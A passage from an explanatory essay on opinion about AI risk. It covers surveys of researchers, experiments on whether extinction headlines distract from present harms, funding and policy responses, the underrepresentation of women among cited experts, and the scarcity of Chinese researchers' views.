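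The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues offers some evidence of how employment affects opinion. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But 43% of company researchers, almost as many as the 47% in universities, thought companies should need creators' explicit permission to train models on their text or images, a rule that would cost the researchers' employers a great deal of money. The difference over public worry might also reflect who chooses to join a company, and an anonymous survey can't show what employees would say to a reporter.

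### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Kate Crawford, Timnit Gebru and others made this complaint before the journal *Nature* took their side in a June 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Randomly chosen groups read five headlines and opening lines about either catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated various dangers.

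The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which people considered more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had read. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms.

The second experiment gave the distraction theory some support. People who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The effect did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

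These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas ministers have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction and treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

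Government and donor actions in late 2023 give mixed evidence on whether attention to catastrophic risks displaces attention to present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work mostly on present harms. But at the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four discussions of risk were about the dangers of the most advanced systems. The clearest case of displacement is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition left out several present harms, though other bodies may have continued to cover them.

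It is also hard to tell what caused what. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, and suggests a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction. In that case, investment and worry would have risen together even if neither caused the other.

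### Whose views are missing

Women made up 6% of the scholars on the Reuters Institute lists and received 6.7% of the mentions. Overall, journalists roughly reproduced an imbalance in who gets cited. But in Britain, ten women shared only 1.4% of the mentions. The lists left out junior researchers by design, so they don't show how often the press quotes doctoral students.

The imbalance can affect which dangers the public hears about. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 81% of respondents were men. Bias was the main worry of 8% of women and 4% of men, so giving the sexes equal weight would raise the overall figure to about 6%. The adjusted figure would not represent the field as it is, but it shows that the worries researchers report depend partly on who gets to be a researcher.

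The lack of sources in other languages is probably a larger gap. In that English-only survey, 8% of those who named a country worked in China, far below China's share of AI research. The Chinese articles Piper and Pearman studied were also in English, and they show what newspapers printed, not what scientists believed. The best public evidence of concern among Chinese researchers is still a few signatures, such as Andrew Yao's on the 2024 Beijing statement and several professors' on the extinction statement.

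Foreign readers are more likely to hear from the Chinese government. When the American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would serve no one's interests, as TechRadar reported in an article also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. He was replying to a proposal that treated a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger, so his answer is weak evidence of what China's scientists think about losing control of AI. Scientists who disagree with him may also risk more by saying so than an American professor who disagrees with Trump, so their silence is especially hard to interpret.
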